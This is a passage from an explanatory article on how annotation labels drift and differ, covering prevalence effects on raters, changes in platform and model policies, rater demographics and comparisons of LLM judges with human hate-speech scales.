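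The first group judged the dots the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group began to call dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, mostly in the middle of the range, where the colour was ambiguous.

Levari and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect. They told some students that blue dots would become rarer, asked others to answer consistently, and offered $10 each to the five most consistent people. The payment seems to have weakened the effect, but none of these measures removed it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

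In the experiment closest to safety labelling, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. In one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals.

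A shift in raters' standards could hide real progress in moderation. Suppose 10% of comments on a website are insults and another 10% are sneers. Raters flag every insult and a fifth of the sneers, so they call 12% of comments toxic. The website then bans its worst users, and insults fall to 2% of comments. By their old standard, raters would now call 4% of comments toxic. But if they start flagging half of the sneers because they rarely see insults, they will report 7%. People who label the answers of successive, safer chatbots might raise their standards in the same way.

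Other research shows that the shift can go in the opposite direction. Airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment, reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and analyzed the responses of 51 people. Without feedback, people again called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When the computer told them after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer of them blue.

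Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep answering "no" and suspect they have become too strict about what counts as blue. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become more cautious. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had just finished the feedback version didn't widen their definition afterwards. In another study that Lyu and colleagues cite, fingerprint examiners missed more rare matches with feedback but showed no shift without it.

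This matters for crowd work, because many labelling companies mix in test items with known answers and tell workers how they did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that varied the share of cancerous cells among these test items. In the experiment, 290 people on a medical labelling platform looked for cancerous blood cells, which appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. When 20% of the test items were cancerous, people giving yes-or-no answers missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the test items were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

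Adding raters may not help, because they all see the same mix of cases. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells. Individuals missed 51.1% of those cells, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more, because voting improves accuracy only if each voter is right more often than wrong. Participants received no feedback in the main part of the experiment, but they knew the exact share of cancerous cells. That fits Lyu and colleagues' explanation, which depends on whether people realise how rare the targets are.

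Specialists can supply the correct label for a blood cell, but raters who get feedback on toxicity learn to follow the opinion of whoever wrote the test items. Still, two batches of toxicity labels could differ because more of the test items in one batch were toxic, even if the guideline was the same and the raters were equally careful. Few people who reuse the labels would know to ask about the mix of test items.

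Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question how general Levari and colleagues' effect is. They cite research that found the effect in judgements of women's body size but not of men's. They also trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. It missed 39% of the rare cases, which is the opposite of what the students did. Because the network had learned from correct answers, it was more like people who get feedback than people who don't. It was also far too simple to support many conclusions about language models as labellers.

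The colour effect seems solid. Lyu and colleagues reproduced it, as did two more experiments reported in a 2025 conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. The evidence on ethical judgements comes mainly from the original 84 students. FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change*, on a website that organises replications, lists the 2018 paper as a candidate, and FORRT is still looking for researchers to repeat the study.

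### Criteria that change during grading

Raters can also change their minds about what they are looking for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed nine people with programming experience as they graded a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets and used the grades to build automatic tests. Their standards changed, which the study calls "criteria drift".

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, started by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they decided to pass answers in which most of the words were proper nouns.

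A label from the first ten minutes of such a session can therefore mean something different from one in the last ten. Forcing people to be consistent can improve a reliability statistic while making the labels worse. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade without thinking it was bad, just to match earlier grades.

People's criteria might not settle even with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, and a new model produces new kinds of output. *Who Validates the Validators?* compares this to judges refining a legal standard as new cases arrive, and suggests asking people to grade again when the outputs change. The study is small, and its participants designed their own tests. Crowd workers with a fixed guideline have less freedom to invent criteria, though they still have to interpret the ones they receive.

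It's also unclear how much people learn from the outputs and how much the outputs distract them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that after people reviewed actual outputs, some themes became less common in their criteria, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. For example, a rater who reads 20 rude answers in a row may forget to check whether the polite ones are dangerous.

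Showing annotators some items twice without telling them can help detect such changes. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers, including whether they found them annoying. Each saw 80 passages twice, and they gave the same label both times for 61 and 67 of them, respectively. One of the annotators marked 5.6% of the passages from 2026 as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day.

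Anyone who compared the two batches would have seen annoyance nearly double. But the passages came in random order, so a stricter mood affected old and new papers alike and distorted comparisons between them less. A team that labels last year's chatbot answers in January and this year's in June lacks this protection, but could get it with little extra work by mixing some of last year's answers into the June batch.

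### When the rules change

Sometimes the change is deliberate and dated in a written policy. Hartmann and colleagues note that platforms have loosened their content rules since 2024. On 7 January 2025, for example, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and began to allow claims that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, which could break Facebook's rules before then.

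Suppose a researcher has 10,000 posts that moderators labelled under an older policy. The moderators marked 800 as hateful, 120 of them only because of a clause that the platform later withdrew. A classifier that follows the current policy perfectly will not flag those 120, so it will appear to miss 15% of the hateful posts when scored against the old labels.

Updating the labels is easy if the moderators recorded which clause each post broke, because the researcher can remove the 120. Otherwise someone has to read all 800 again. If the platform had made its rules stricter instead, the affected posts would be among the 9,200 that moderators had approved, and finding them would take much more work.

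Whether to update the labels depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to predict Facebook's current moderation needs labels that follow Meta's new rules. A researcher who studies hatred of gay people may have good reason to keep the old labels, since the rule change did not alter what hatred is.

AI companies also change their rules for chatbots. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the five values that the guidance is now organised around, including honesty and harm minimisation. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed advice on style.

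A rater in 2025 might have preferred one answer to another only because the second broke a style rule. The label still accurately records that choice, but a developer who uses it in December 2026 to judge which answer fits the Model Spec may be enforcing advice that OpenAI has dropped. Labels on requests for weapons instructions would probably be much less affected, because OpenAI can restructure the document without changing the verdict on clear cases. Re-labelling a few hundred old examples under the new text would show how many verdicts changed.

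*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained language models on Polish texts from before 1918, shows how to separate the effect of a rule change from other changes. Five present-day language models judged whether 301 passages written by the historical models were prejudiced. Between two rounds of judging, the researchers amended the written criterion so that a passage would no longer count as "unclear" just because it broke off in the middle. Four judges received the amendment, and their "unclear" verdicts fell from 101 to 27. The fifth kept the old wording, and its "unclear" verdicts rose from 3 to 9.

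The amendment probably caused the drop, because the fifth judge's verdicts did not fall. But it hardly affected the main result. No judge's rate of "prejudiced" verdicts moved by more than 1.7 percentage points, whereas the judges' rates in the second round ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. Swapping one judge for another could have changed the result far more than the amendment did.

A language model may not change its labels when given new information. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most LLM judges kept the same safety verdict on a large majority of samples when they received additional context, and changed it mostly for unfamiliar content. Models can easily follow an instruction about broken-off passages, but may have more trouble with a policy that reverses a common view of what is harmful. A company that rewrites its policy should therefore check that its automated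 labeller's verdicts have changed.

### When the change is a correction

Changing labels can also be useful, because old ones can be wrong. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". It would have been strange to keep that fault just to keep scores comparable. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without announcing it, but they also say that new slurs and coded language justified updating it.

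The changes that Pozzobon and colleagues found look at least partly like corrections. Many of the texts whose scores fell most contained non-American names and places or technical terms such as "Bitcoin", and many of those whose scores rose most contained slurs. These are extreme cases, so they don't show that the new version was right about most of the 10,000 prompts it reclassified. Nobody had people relabel those prompts to check.

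Changing a guideline can also make a failing labelling project workable. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three people looked for arguments with unstated premises in tweets. Their agreement beyond chance rose from 0.018 on the first set to 0.454 after two rounds of revisions. The revisions also narrowed the range of tweets, so the task may have become easier. Even so, the first labels had too little agreement to be worth keeping for comparison.

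One way to tell a correction from drift is to ask whether the reason for the change also applies to the old cases. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), someone scoring medical cases by criteria such as blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more dangerous for children. That was also true of the cases already scored, so the right response is to rescore them. The students who rejected more research proposals had no such reason. They had only seen fewer bad proposals recently, and the dot experiments suggest that seeing many bad ones again would have moved their standards back.

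Levari and colleagues take no position on whether expanding a concept is good or bad, but they accept that some concepts should expand. A shopper who finds no yellow bananas can reasonably count a speckled one as ripe, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Toxicity resembles both cases, because a community that has got rid of threats may sensibly deal with sneering next, but it would be wrong to conclude that it is as toxic as ever.

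An updated label can therefore be more valid for today's comments but less comparable with last year's labels. A moderator deciding what to hide today should use the updated label. Someone who wants to know whether a website has improved since 2018 needs one standard for both years, and can often use the updated label by applying it to the old comments too. Where that would be too expensive, scoring a sample of the same texts with both the old and the new instrument shows how much of the apparent trend came from the switch. Anyone who still needs the old scores from Perspective for that comparison has until 31 December to collect them.

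## Human raters from different populations

Having two groups of people label the same texts can also show whether they label alike. The platform in the first section, whose users are younger than the five original raters, could ask some users to judge a few hundred of the old newspaper comments. The two sets of labels are bound to differ somewhere, and the platform would have to work out why.

### The same disagreement from different causes

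Suppose the original raters and the platform's users both label 100 comments and disagree about 20 of them. This could happen in at least three ways:

| Cause | Labels | If everyone labels the comments again |
|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds | The raters flag 20 comments. The users flag the same 20 and also 20 milder ones | The users flag the milder ones again |
| Different constructs | Each group flags 30, and 20 of these are the same. The raters' other 10 contain swearing, and the users' other 10 are polite attacks on a religion | Each group flags the same comments as before |
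| Random error | Each group flags 30, and 20 of these are the same. The others have nothing in common | Many of the disputed labels change |

Raw agreement is 80% in every row, and kappa is between 0.52 and 0.55, so the platform can't tell from either figure why the raters and users disagree. But whether it can use the old labels depends on the reason. If only the thresholds differ, the raters' votes may still rank the comments correctly for the users, and the platform can choose a lower cut-off. If the disagreement comes from random error, more raters would reduce it. If the users mean something else by "toxic", neither remedy will help.

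Real groups can differ in all of these ways at once, which is why researchers need data that let them estimate each separately.

### One scale for 11,143 raters

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus consists of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. In August and September 2019, 11,143 US crowd workers answered ten questions about the comments, covering subjects such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. Kennedy and colleagues analysed the answers with the Rasch model, which separates a rater's severity from a comment's hatefulness.

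The workers often gave different answers. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports agreement below 0.5 on each of the ten questions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree. Yet Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the comments' scores, meaning that, under the model, 94% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between comments.

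Both figures can be right. Suppose three people judge a sneer, a slur and a death threat. One flags all three, another flags the slur and the threat, and the last flags only the threat. All three people agree only about the threat, but their answers fit the same order of seriousness, and the model can attribute the differences to how severe each rater is. Someone who flagged the sneer but not the threat would fit the scale badly.

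A standard formula converts a reliability $R$ into the number of levels that the scores can distinguish:

$$G=\sqrt{\frac{R}{1-R}},\qquad H=\frac{4G+1}{3}$$

For $R=0.94$, $G$ is about 4 and $H$ is about 5.6, so the scale can separate five or six levels of hatefulness. The estimates of rater severity also had a reliability of 94%, so the differences in severity between raters are mostly real, and a comment's raw votes depend partly on which raters it got.

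The 94% reliability for comments would probably be lower in ordinary use. Kennedy and colleagues deliberately included many very hateful and many supportive comments, which makes differences between comments larger relative to error. With the same error and a quarter of the true variation, reliability would fall to about 80%. The model also treats a worker's ten answers about a comment as separate pieces of evidence, but they provide less evidence than that if the worker bases them all on one overall impression.

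The good fit to one scale is also partly a result of the data cleaning. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the project excluded people who worked too fast, seemed to be outside the United States, had extreme severities, or gave answers that fitted the model too poorly or suspiciously well. This left 39,565 comments and 8,472 raters, about three quarters of the original number. Removing careless workers is sensible, but someone with a coherent and unusual idea of hate speech may also fit the model poorly, and the cleaned data can't show how common such people were.

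More than 80% of the raters identified as white. A comment assigned four raters at random from such a pool has at least a 41% chance of getting only white raters. The model can adjust for how strict those four people are, but it has no data on how anyone else would have read the comment.

### Factor analysis with raters as the test-takers

Sang and Stanton ran one of the few direct tests of invariance across groups of raters in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021). They collected 98 definitions of hate speech, interviewed researchers, and had experts write 39 statements such as "This post encourages violence". Then 170 people used these statements to judge a hateful post and a neutral one. Sang and Stanton discarded the statements that worked badly, which left 13 measuring five dimensions, including violence and groundless accusation.

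They split the raters by age and forced more and more of the factor model to be equal in both groups. A small p-value means that the model fitted significantly worse after the new restriction:

| Level | What became equal | Increase in chi-squared | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | Loadings | 8.8 | 0.36 |
| Strong | Intercepts | 4.4 | 0.82 |
| Strict | Error variances | 44.0 | 0.00003 |

Only strict invariance failed, and the test cannot support Sang and Stanton's conclusion that older people hold different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations. The raters here take the place of test-takers, so the construct is, for example, how violent a rater finds the post. The results suggest that one group's answers scatter more around the values that the model predicts, but they give no reason to think that the statements measure the construct differently in older and younger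 people. The extra scatter could still produce different yes-or-no labels from groups with the same average opinion, as in the earlier example with a cut-off of 4.

The evidence for equal loadings and intercepts is also weak, because 143 of the 170 raters were aged 18 to 33 and only 27 were older. A test with so few people in one group can easily miss a real difference. The failure of strict invariance isn't clear-cut either, because the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises complicated models, was better (lower) for the strict model (6,203) than for the strong one (6,226).

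Sang and Stanton also divided the raters at the median on each of five personality traits. Strict invariance failed again, and strong invariance failed in one case, where more and less conscientious raters had different intercepts on the violence statements (p = 0.047). Because the study tested several traits and dimensions, a p-value this close to 0.05 could be due to chance, and the result needs repeating. The whole study also needs repeating with other posts, since something peculiar to the one hateful post it used could have caused any of these differences.

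### Comments about the rater's own group

People might use the same scale for most comments but react differently when a comment attacks their own group. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, looked for this in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. One comment told a "dumb black" woman to shut up. Black raters found it more disrespectful, humiliating and hateful than white raters did, though the two groups agreed about how violent it was.

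To see whether this was typical, they estimated each rater's severity twice, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. They could do this for 4,276 Black or white raters. After adjusting for the comments' hatefulness, the median Black rater's odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high for comments about Black people as for comments about white people. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97.

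The gap between Black and white raters is 0.38 on the model's log-odds scale. Where a white rater had a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers, an otherwise similar Black rater would have about a 59% chance. On the delta scale that the Educational Testing Service uses for school tests, the gap is about 0.9, well below the 1.5 needed to count as large. Raters also varied widely within each group, so knowing a rater's race wouldn't tell you much about their labels.

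Most individual raters showed no significant tendency in either direction. That is weak evidence that they had none, because each rater judged only 26 comments, not all of them about Black or white people. In a separate analysis of eight racial groups, raters were generally more likely to see hate in comments about their own group. The effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters, but not for Latino raters, despite plenty of data from them in the corpus.

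The model can show that two groups differ, but not which is right. If Black raters see more hate in comments about Black people, they may recognise insults that others miss, or the same insults may hurt them more. Sachdeva and colleagues favour the judgement of the targeted minority and suggest training white raters to become equally sensitive. They reject the same argument where a group's sensitivity would support white supremacy. Their position is morally defensible, but it does not follow from the measurements.

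Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, studied which wording leads to high hate scores. They compared white raters with all others, using 44,813 judgements of comments about people of colour from the same corpus. A model based on the comments' wording and the raters' race explained 66% of the variation in scores. Letting the effect of wording depend on race explained only 1.9% of the remaining variation, or about 0.6% of the total, so the two groups responded to largely the same features of the text. White raters seemed to react more to openly violent words, but the words that distinguished the groups changed considerably when the researchers represented the text in another way.

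A rater's opinion of the group a post targets may also affect how they label it. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 American adults to rate eight groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and liberals, for warmth and competence. The participants then labelled 56 posts, seven about each group, using a short definition of hate speech. They labelled more posts as hate speech when the posts were about groups they considered more competent. Each extra point on the eight-point competence scale was associated with 3% more hate labels, which compounds to about 23% from the bottom of the scale to the top. Warmth ratings made no significant difference.

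Experts had already disagreed about the posts, so the effect may be smaller for clearer cases. Even so, it is a form of differential item functioning that researchers would miss if they recorded only raters' age, race and gender. For example, two white men of the same age could apply different thresholds to posts about immigrants because one has a lower opinion of immigrants.

### Separate rater pools and their classifiers

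Someone who suspects that labels reflect the wrong population can collect new ones from the right population. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* did this for 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, two thirds of them chosen because they mentioned Black or LGBTQ people. Each comment received ratings from five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and five from neither group, for a total of 382,500 sets of answers.

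*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* found small average differences between rater pools. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's, so if LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, control raters would call about 9.6% toxic. The control and African American pools didn't differ significantly on toxicity, but the control pool's odds of seeing a threat were 0.71 times the African American pool's, and it was slightly more likely to see an insult.

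A small average difference between rater pools can hide disagreements in opposite directions. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. For example, four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters and none of the control raters objected to a comment calling homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour.

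These examples make sense, but they come from a search for the largest differences among thousands of comments, and some large differences would appear by chance. If half the people in every group would rate a comment "toxic" (−1) and half "not toxic" (1), the average ratings of two random pools of five would differ by at least one point 11% of the time. Most comments are less divisive than that, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 12%. A second control pool would have shown how much chance explains. Identity seems to play a part, since 71% of the strongly disputed comments mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages matched.

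The researchers then trained one classifier on each pool's labels. The table shows the probability that each classifier gives a toxic text a higher score than a harmless one, for three existing sets of test cases:

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of hate speech tests | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
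| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The classifier trained on LGBTQ labels did best on HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments, while the one trained on African American labels did the reverse. There was only one classifier per rater pool, so some of these gaps may come from randomness in training. Other people labeled the test sets, so the results can't show which classifier best predicts what LGBTQ or African American readers find toxic.

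Another test measured how well the classifiers ranked harmless comments containing an identity word below toxic comments without it. The LGBTQ classifier did better than the control for "queer", "homosexual" and "Muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The African American classifier did better than the control for "Muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer", so labels from one minority evidently can't replace labels from another.

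*ModelCitizens* (2025) contains about 40,000 labels from 828 US raters on posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Latinos and women. Half of the labels come from members of the group that the post is about, and half from other people. Anyone who reuses the data can compare the two halves, or decide whose judgement to count, before training a classifier.

### Chatbot safety in the United States and India

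All of these studies used American raters or English-language posts, usually both. DICES, a set of chatbot conversations published by Aroyo and colleagues in 2023, adds raters from India. In its larger part, DICES-990, people tried to provoke a chatbot in 990 conversations, and 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, judged the safety of its last reply. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can predict human answers, reuses these judgements and reports an average of 72 answers per question.

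When about 36 raters from each country judge a reply and their opinions are evenly split, the margin of error for the difference between the countries is roughly 23 percentage points. With five raters per country, it would be about 62 points. DICES-990 can therefore show large national differences on a particular reply that an ordinary dataset would miss. Conclusions about the two countries in general are less certain because they rest on fewer than 90 people from each.

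One question asks whether the reply is unsafe "for any reason", including violence, bad advice, stereotypes and false claims, which makes differences between countries hard to interpret. An American and an Indian rater might both say yes, one because of a stereotype and the other because of a false medical claim. If their countries' averages differed, the answers to this question alone wouldn't show whether the raters had different thresholds or were looking for different things. The raters also answered more specific questions about each reply, and anyone who reuses the data should compare the countries on those too.

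### Disagreement that demographic groups don't explain

When raters disagree, researchers often want to know which group is responsible. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) examined how much of the polarisation in four datasets could be explained by differences between groups of raters. They measure polarisation by drawing a histogram of the answers to a comment and looking for a second peak. Suppose ten people use a five-point scale, and the numbers choosing each point are 5, 1, 0, 1 and 3. The count rises by two between the fourth and fifth points, and dividing this rise by the main peak, 5, gives a polarisation of 0.4. A histogram with only one peak scores zero.

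Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos then searched the raters of each comment or conversation for a group of at least three whose answers had no second peak. If no such group exists, dividing the raters by race, politics or any other trait cannot fully explain the polarisation. In two datasets that mostly had five or six raters per comment, they found many comments with no such group. They found no such conversations in DICES, where each conversation had about 70 to 120 raters.

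The number of raters explains much of this contrast. If five people answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, no three of them give the same or neighbouring answers, so every possible group looks polarised. But when the only answers are yes, no and unsure, any seven people must include three who agree, and those three count as an unpolarised group. Five raters are therefore too few to tell whether demographic differences matter in the comments with unexplained polarisation. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that about 20 per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate.

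They also compared real demographic groups with random groups of the same size. Ethnicity made a significant difference in three of the four datasets, and gender in two. The effects were often small. In DICES-990, for instance, the values for men and women were 0.028 and −0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1. The direction of the effects is uncertain, because the paper's formula gives a positive value when a group is unusually divided within itself, but they interpret a positive value as disagreement with other groups.

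Raters' opinions of a post may predict their toxicity labels better than their demographics do. *Who and What?* (2026) tested many rater characteristics as predictors of toxicity labels in three splits of a dataset. Only two predicted the labels in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing the post and whether they thought it should be removed. This isn't surprising, since someone who wants a post removed has nearly called it toxic already. But it means that raters who match a new population in age and gender won't necessarily give the same labels.

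### When the question is vague

Raters can also disagree because they understand the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which some raters take to mean informative. Others might take it to mean kind or brief. Two people who want the same things from a chatbot could then choose different answers as more "helpful".

Raters may disagree because they interpret the question differently. Asking the same people again won't reveal this, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends asking raters how they understood the question and testing for differential item functioning. It may be right to give people different chatbots if their disagreement reflects different values, but if it comes from the wording, developers should fix the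 question first.

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed criteria made people agree far more about which posts were hateful, but a short definition didn't help. A short definition can influence raters without making them agree. In an earlier study cited by Sang and Stanton, people who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct partly adjusted their opinions to it, but their agreement was low (alpha = 0.29).

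The raters who agreed closely under detailed criteria may have set their own views aside, as the instructions asked, so their agreement doesn't prove that they already shared a view. Under the prescriptive approach, a rater who departs from the criteria counts as mistaken, whatever group they belong to. Prescriptive labels can be reused for another population that accepts the same criteria, provided that its raters can apply them equally well. Descriptive labels record the opinions of the people who gave them, so reusing them for another population requires evidence that its members would answer as the original raters did.

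*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* studied how raters' identities affect their judgements. The researchers accepted only raters who got at least 75% of the screening questions right, and explained the correct answer when a rater made a mistake. They left ambiguous examples about the identity groups out of the screening to avoid teaching raters the answers they were studying. The screening may still have made the rater pools more alike in how they judged ordinary insults.

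Narrower questions can help separate wording problems from real differences of opinion. *Just a strange pic* (2025) analysed the comments that raters from diverse backgrounds wrote while judging the safety of AI-generated images. The raters often took image quality into account, and some gave moral reasons that the official harm categories didn't cover. One rater might mark an image of a badly distorted face as unsafe because it is disturbing, while another treats the distortion as a drawing error. If researchers ask about quality separately and the two then agree about safety, the wording of the original question caused the disagreement. If they still disagree, the researchers can ask separately whether the image could hurt the viewer and whether it could hurt someone else, a distinction that *Just a strange pic* recommends.

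## Language models as raters in place of people

Asking people several separate questions about every image or comment is expensive, so many projects now use an LLM judge instead. These projects reuse questions and scales that other researchers validated with human raters. Researchers have developed several ways to check whether the labels still mean the same thing when an LLM assigns them.

### Nine models answer the hate speech questions

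In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave nine language models the ten questions from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Kennedy and colleagues had built the corpus's scale from the answers of US crowd workers. The models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B. Each model labelled 5,990 comments once, though two models refused a few.

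The language models ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people did. Comment scores from a Rasch model fitted only to the language models' answers had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scale. Someone sorting comments from least to most hateful could therefore use either set of scores.

A ranking doesn't show how readily a rater flags comments. To measure this, Sachdeva and Boudol took 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each, fixed the comments' scores at the human values, and estimated each model's severity on the human scale. As in earlier studies of this corpus, a rater with higher severity flags less. All nine models had lower severity than the median person, so they flag more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to the human median at −0.18, and Llama was furthest at −1.27. When a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers,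 GPT-5.4 has a 54% chance of choosing the one that rates the comment as more hateful, and Llama has a 78% chance.

All nine models are below the human median. That isn't strange for any one model, since half of all people are below it too, but nine people picked at random would all be below it only once in 512 tries. A crowd includes lenient and strict raters who partly cancel each other out, whereas a panel of these nine models would flag too much however the platform combined their votes.

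More capable models tended to flag less. Across 33 models, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of capability. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that better judgement or changes in how companies train newer models could explain this. Today's strongest models may therefore be closer to the median person than these nine were, but confirming this would require testing them.

### The difference depends on the question

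A single severity for each model hides large differences between the ten questions. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for every combination of question and model, which shows whether a model is stricter or more lenient on that question than its overall severity predicts. Of the 90 terms, 30 were significant. Chance would produce only about nine, even at the 10% level, the loosest threshold marked in their charts.

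All nine models were especially likely to label comments as hate speech. They were generally less likely than expected to label a comment as dehumanising a group, calling for violence or calling for genocide. One comment, for example, swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people labelled it dehumanising, but only 22% of the models did. Another described violence against disabled people. Nearly 90% of both people and models labelled it violent, but 75% of people also labelled it genocidal, compared with 11% of models.

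The models seem to apply the severe questions more literally than people do. The genocide question is whether a comment "calls for the deliberate killing of a large group of people", and a comment can support violence without going that far. The models' answers may fit the wording better, but the scale's scores depend on how people answered. If a person's yes usually means "this is about as bad as it gets" and a model's yes means that the comment literally proposes mass killing, the two answers are different labels, even if the model's is more accurate.

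The broad use of "hate speech" has a different explanation, according to Sachdeva and Boudol. The models tended to apply the term whenever negative language appeared near the name of a group, possibly because of safety training. A platform that replaced its human raters with these models would probably find more hate speech and less dehumanisation in the same comments.

### High agreement on a scale that doesn't work

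The models didn't use the five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", as a five-step scale. Many projects would still have approved them after checking only how well they agreed with each other. On the violence question, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758 among the models and 0.697 among people.

The Rasch model has a threshold for each move up to the next answer, and these thresholds should rise. Otherwise, some answers in the middle are never the most likely ones. Suppose a question has three answers, and a comment is exactly halfway up its scale:

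| Thresholds | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordered: −1, then 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Disordered: 1, then −1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |

In the second row, raters mostly skip "neither" and jump from "disagree" to "agree". They can still agree about nearly every comment, because most comments are clearly violent or clearly not. But a researcher who averages their answers will treat "neither" as a moderate amount of violence, when it is closer to an answer raters give rarely and by accident. The models' thresholds were in the wrong order for the violence, genocide and dehumanisation questions.

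The problem comes partly from the questions. Kennedy's group had found that people didn't use all five answers properly on these questions either, and had reduced each to yes or no. A high alpha would have hidden the problem for both people and models. Merging answers in the same way may fix it for models.

Models can also agree closely with each other where they agree least with people. On the overall hate speech question, alpha was 0.861 among the models and 0.662 among people. But the average weighted kappa between a model and the median human answer was 0.700, the lowest of all ten questions. The models' ratings reflected a shared standard for hate speech that differed somewhat from the human one.

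### Question order and the group a comment is about

Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the questions, so that genocide came first and general sentiment last. Most models then flagged less, but the change was significant only for the four least capable of the nine. Their odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by a factor of between 1.31 (MiniMax M2.5) and 1.84 (GPT-OSS 120B). A 50% chance would become 43% for MiniMax M2.5 and 35% for GPT-OSS 120B. Nobody gave people the reversed questions, so the experiment doesn't show that models are more sensitive to order than people are. The results are still a reason to keep the original order when reusing the questions with a weaker model.

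Asking each question in a separate prompt made little difference to most models, but MiniMax's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03, a bigger change than reversing the order caused.

The models' severity also varied with the group a comment was about. In 82 of the 126 combinations of nine models and 14 groups, severity differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. With thousands of comments, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the direction is more informative than the count. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. The more capable models flagged comments about Black people less readily than expected, while the less capable ones flagged them more readily, so a platform that upgraded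 its model could reverse the bias.

"Bias" here means a difference from the human scores. If the corpus's mostly white raters missed some of the hatred in comments about Muslims, a model that detected it would look oversensitive.

### Can a model take one person's place?

The Rasch analysis shows how a model differs from people, but not how much difference is acceptable. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding that. The rule requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

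The test compares how well one person and the model each agree with the other people who labeled the same items. Suppose Ana is one of three people who label 100 comments. She and the model agree equally well with the other two people on 75 comments, she agrees better on 15, and the model agrees better on 10, so Ana is ahead by 5 percentage points. Because a model is cheaper, the test allows it a margin of 10 points if Ana is a crowd worker and 20 if she is an expert.

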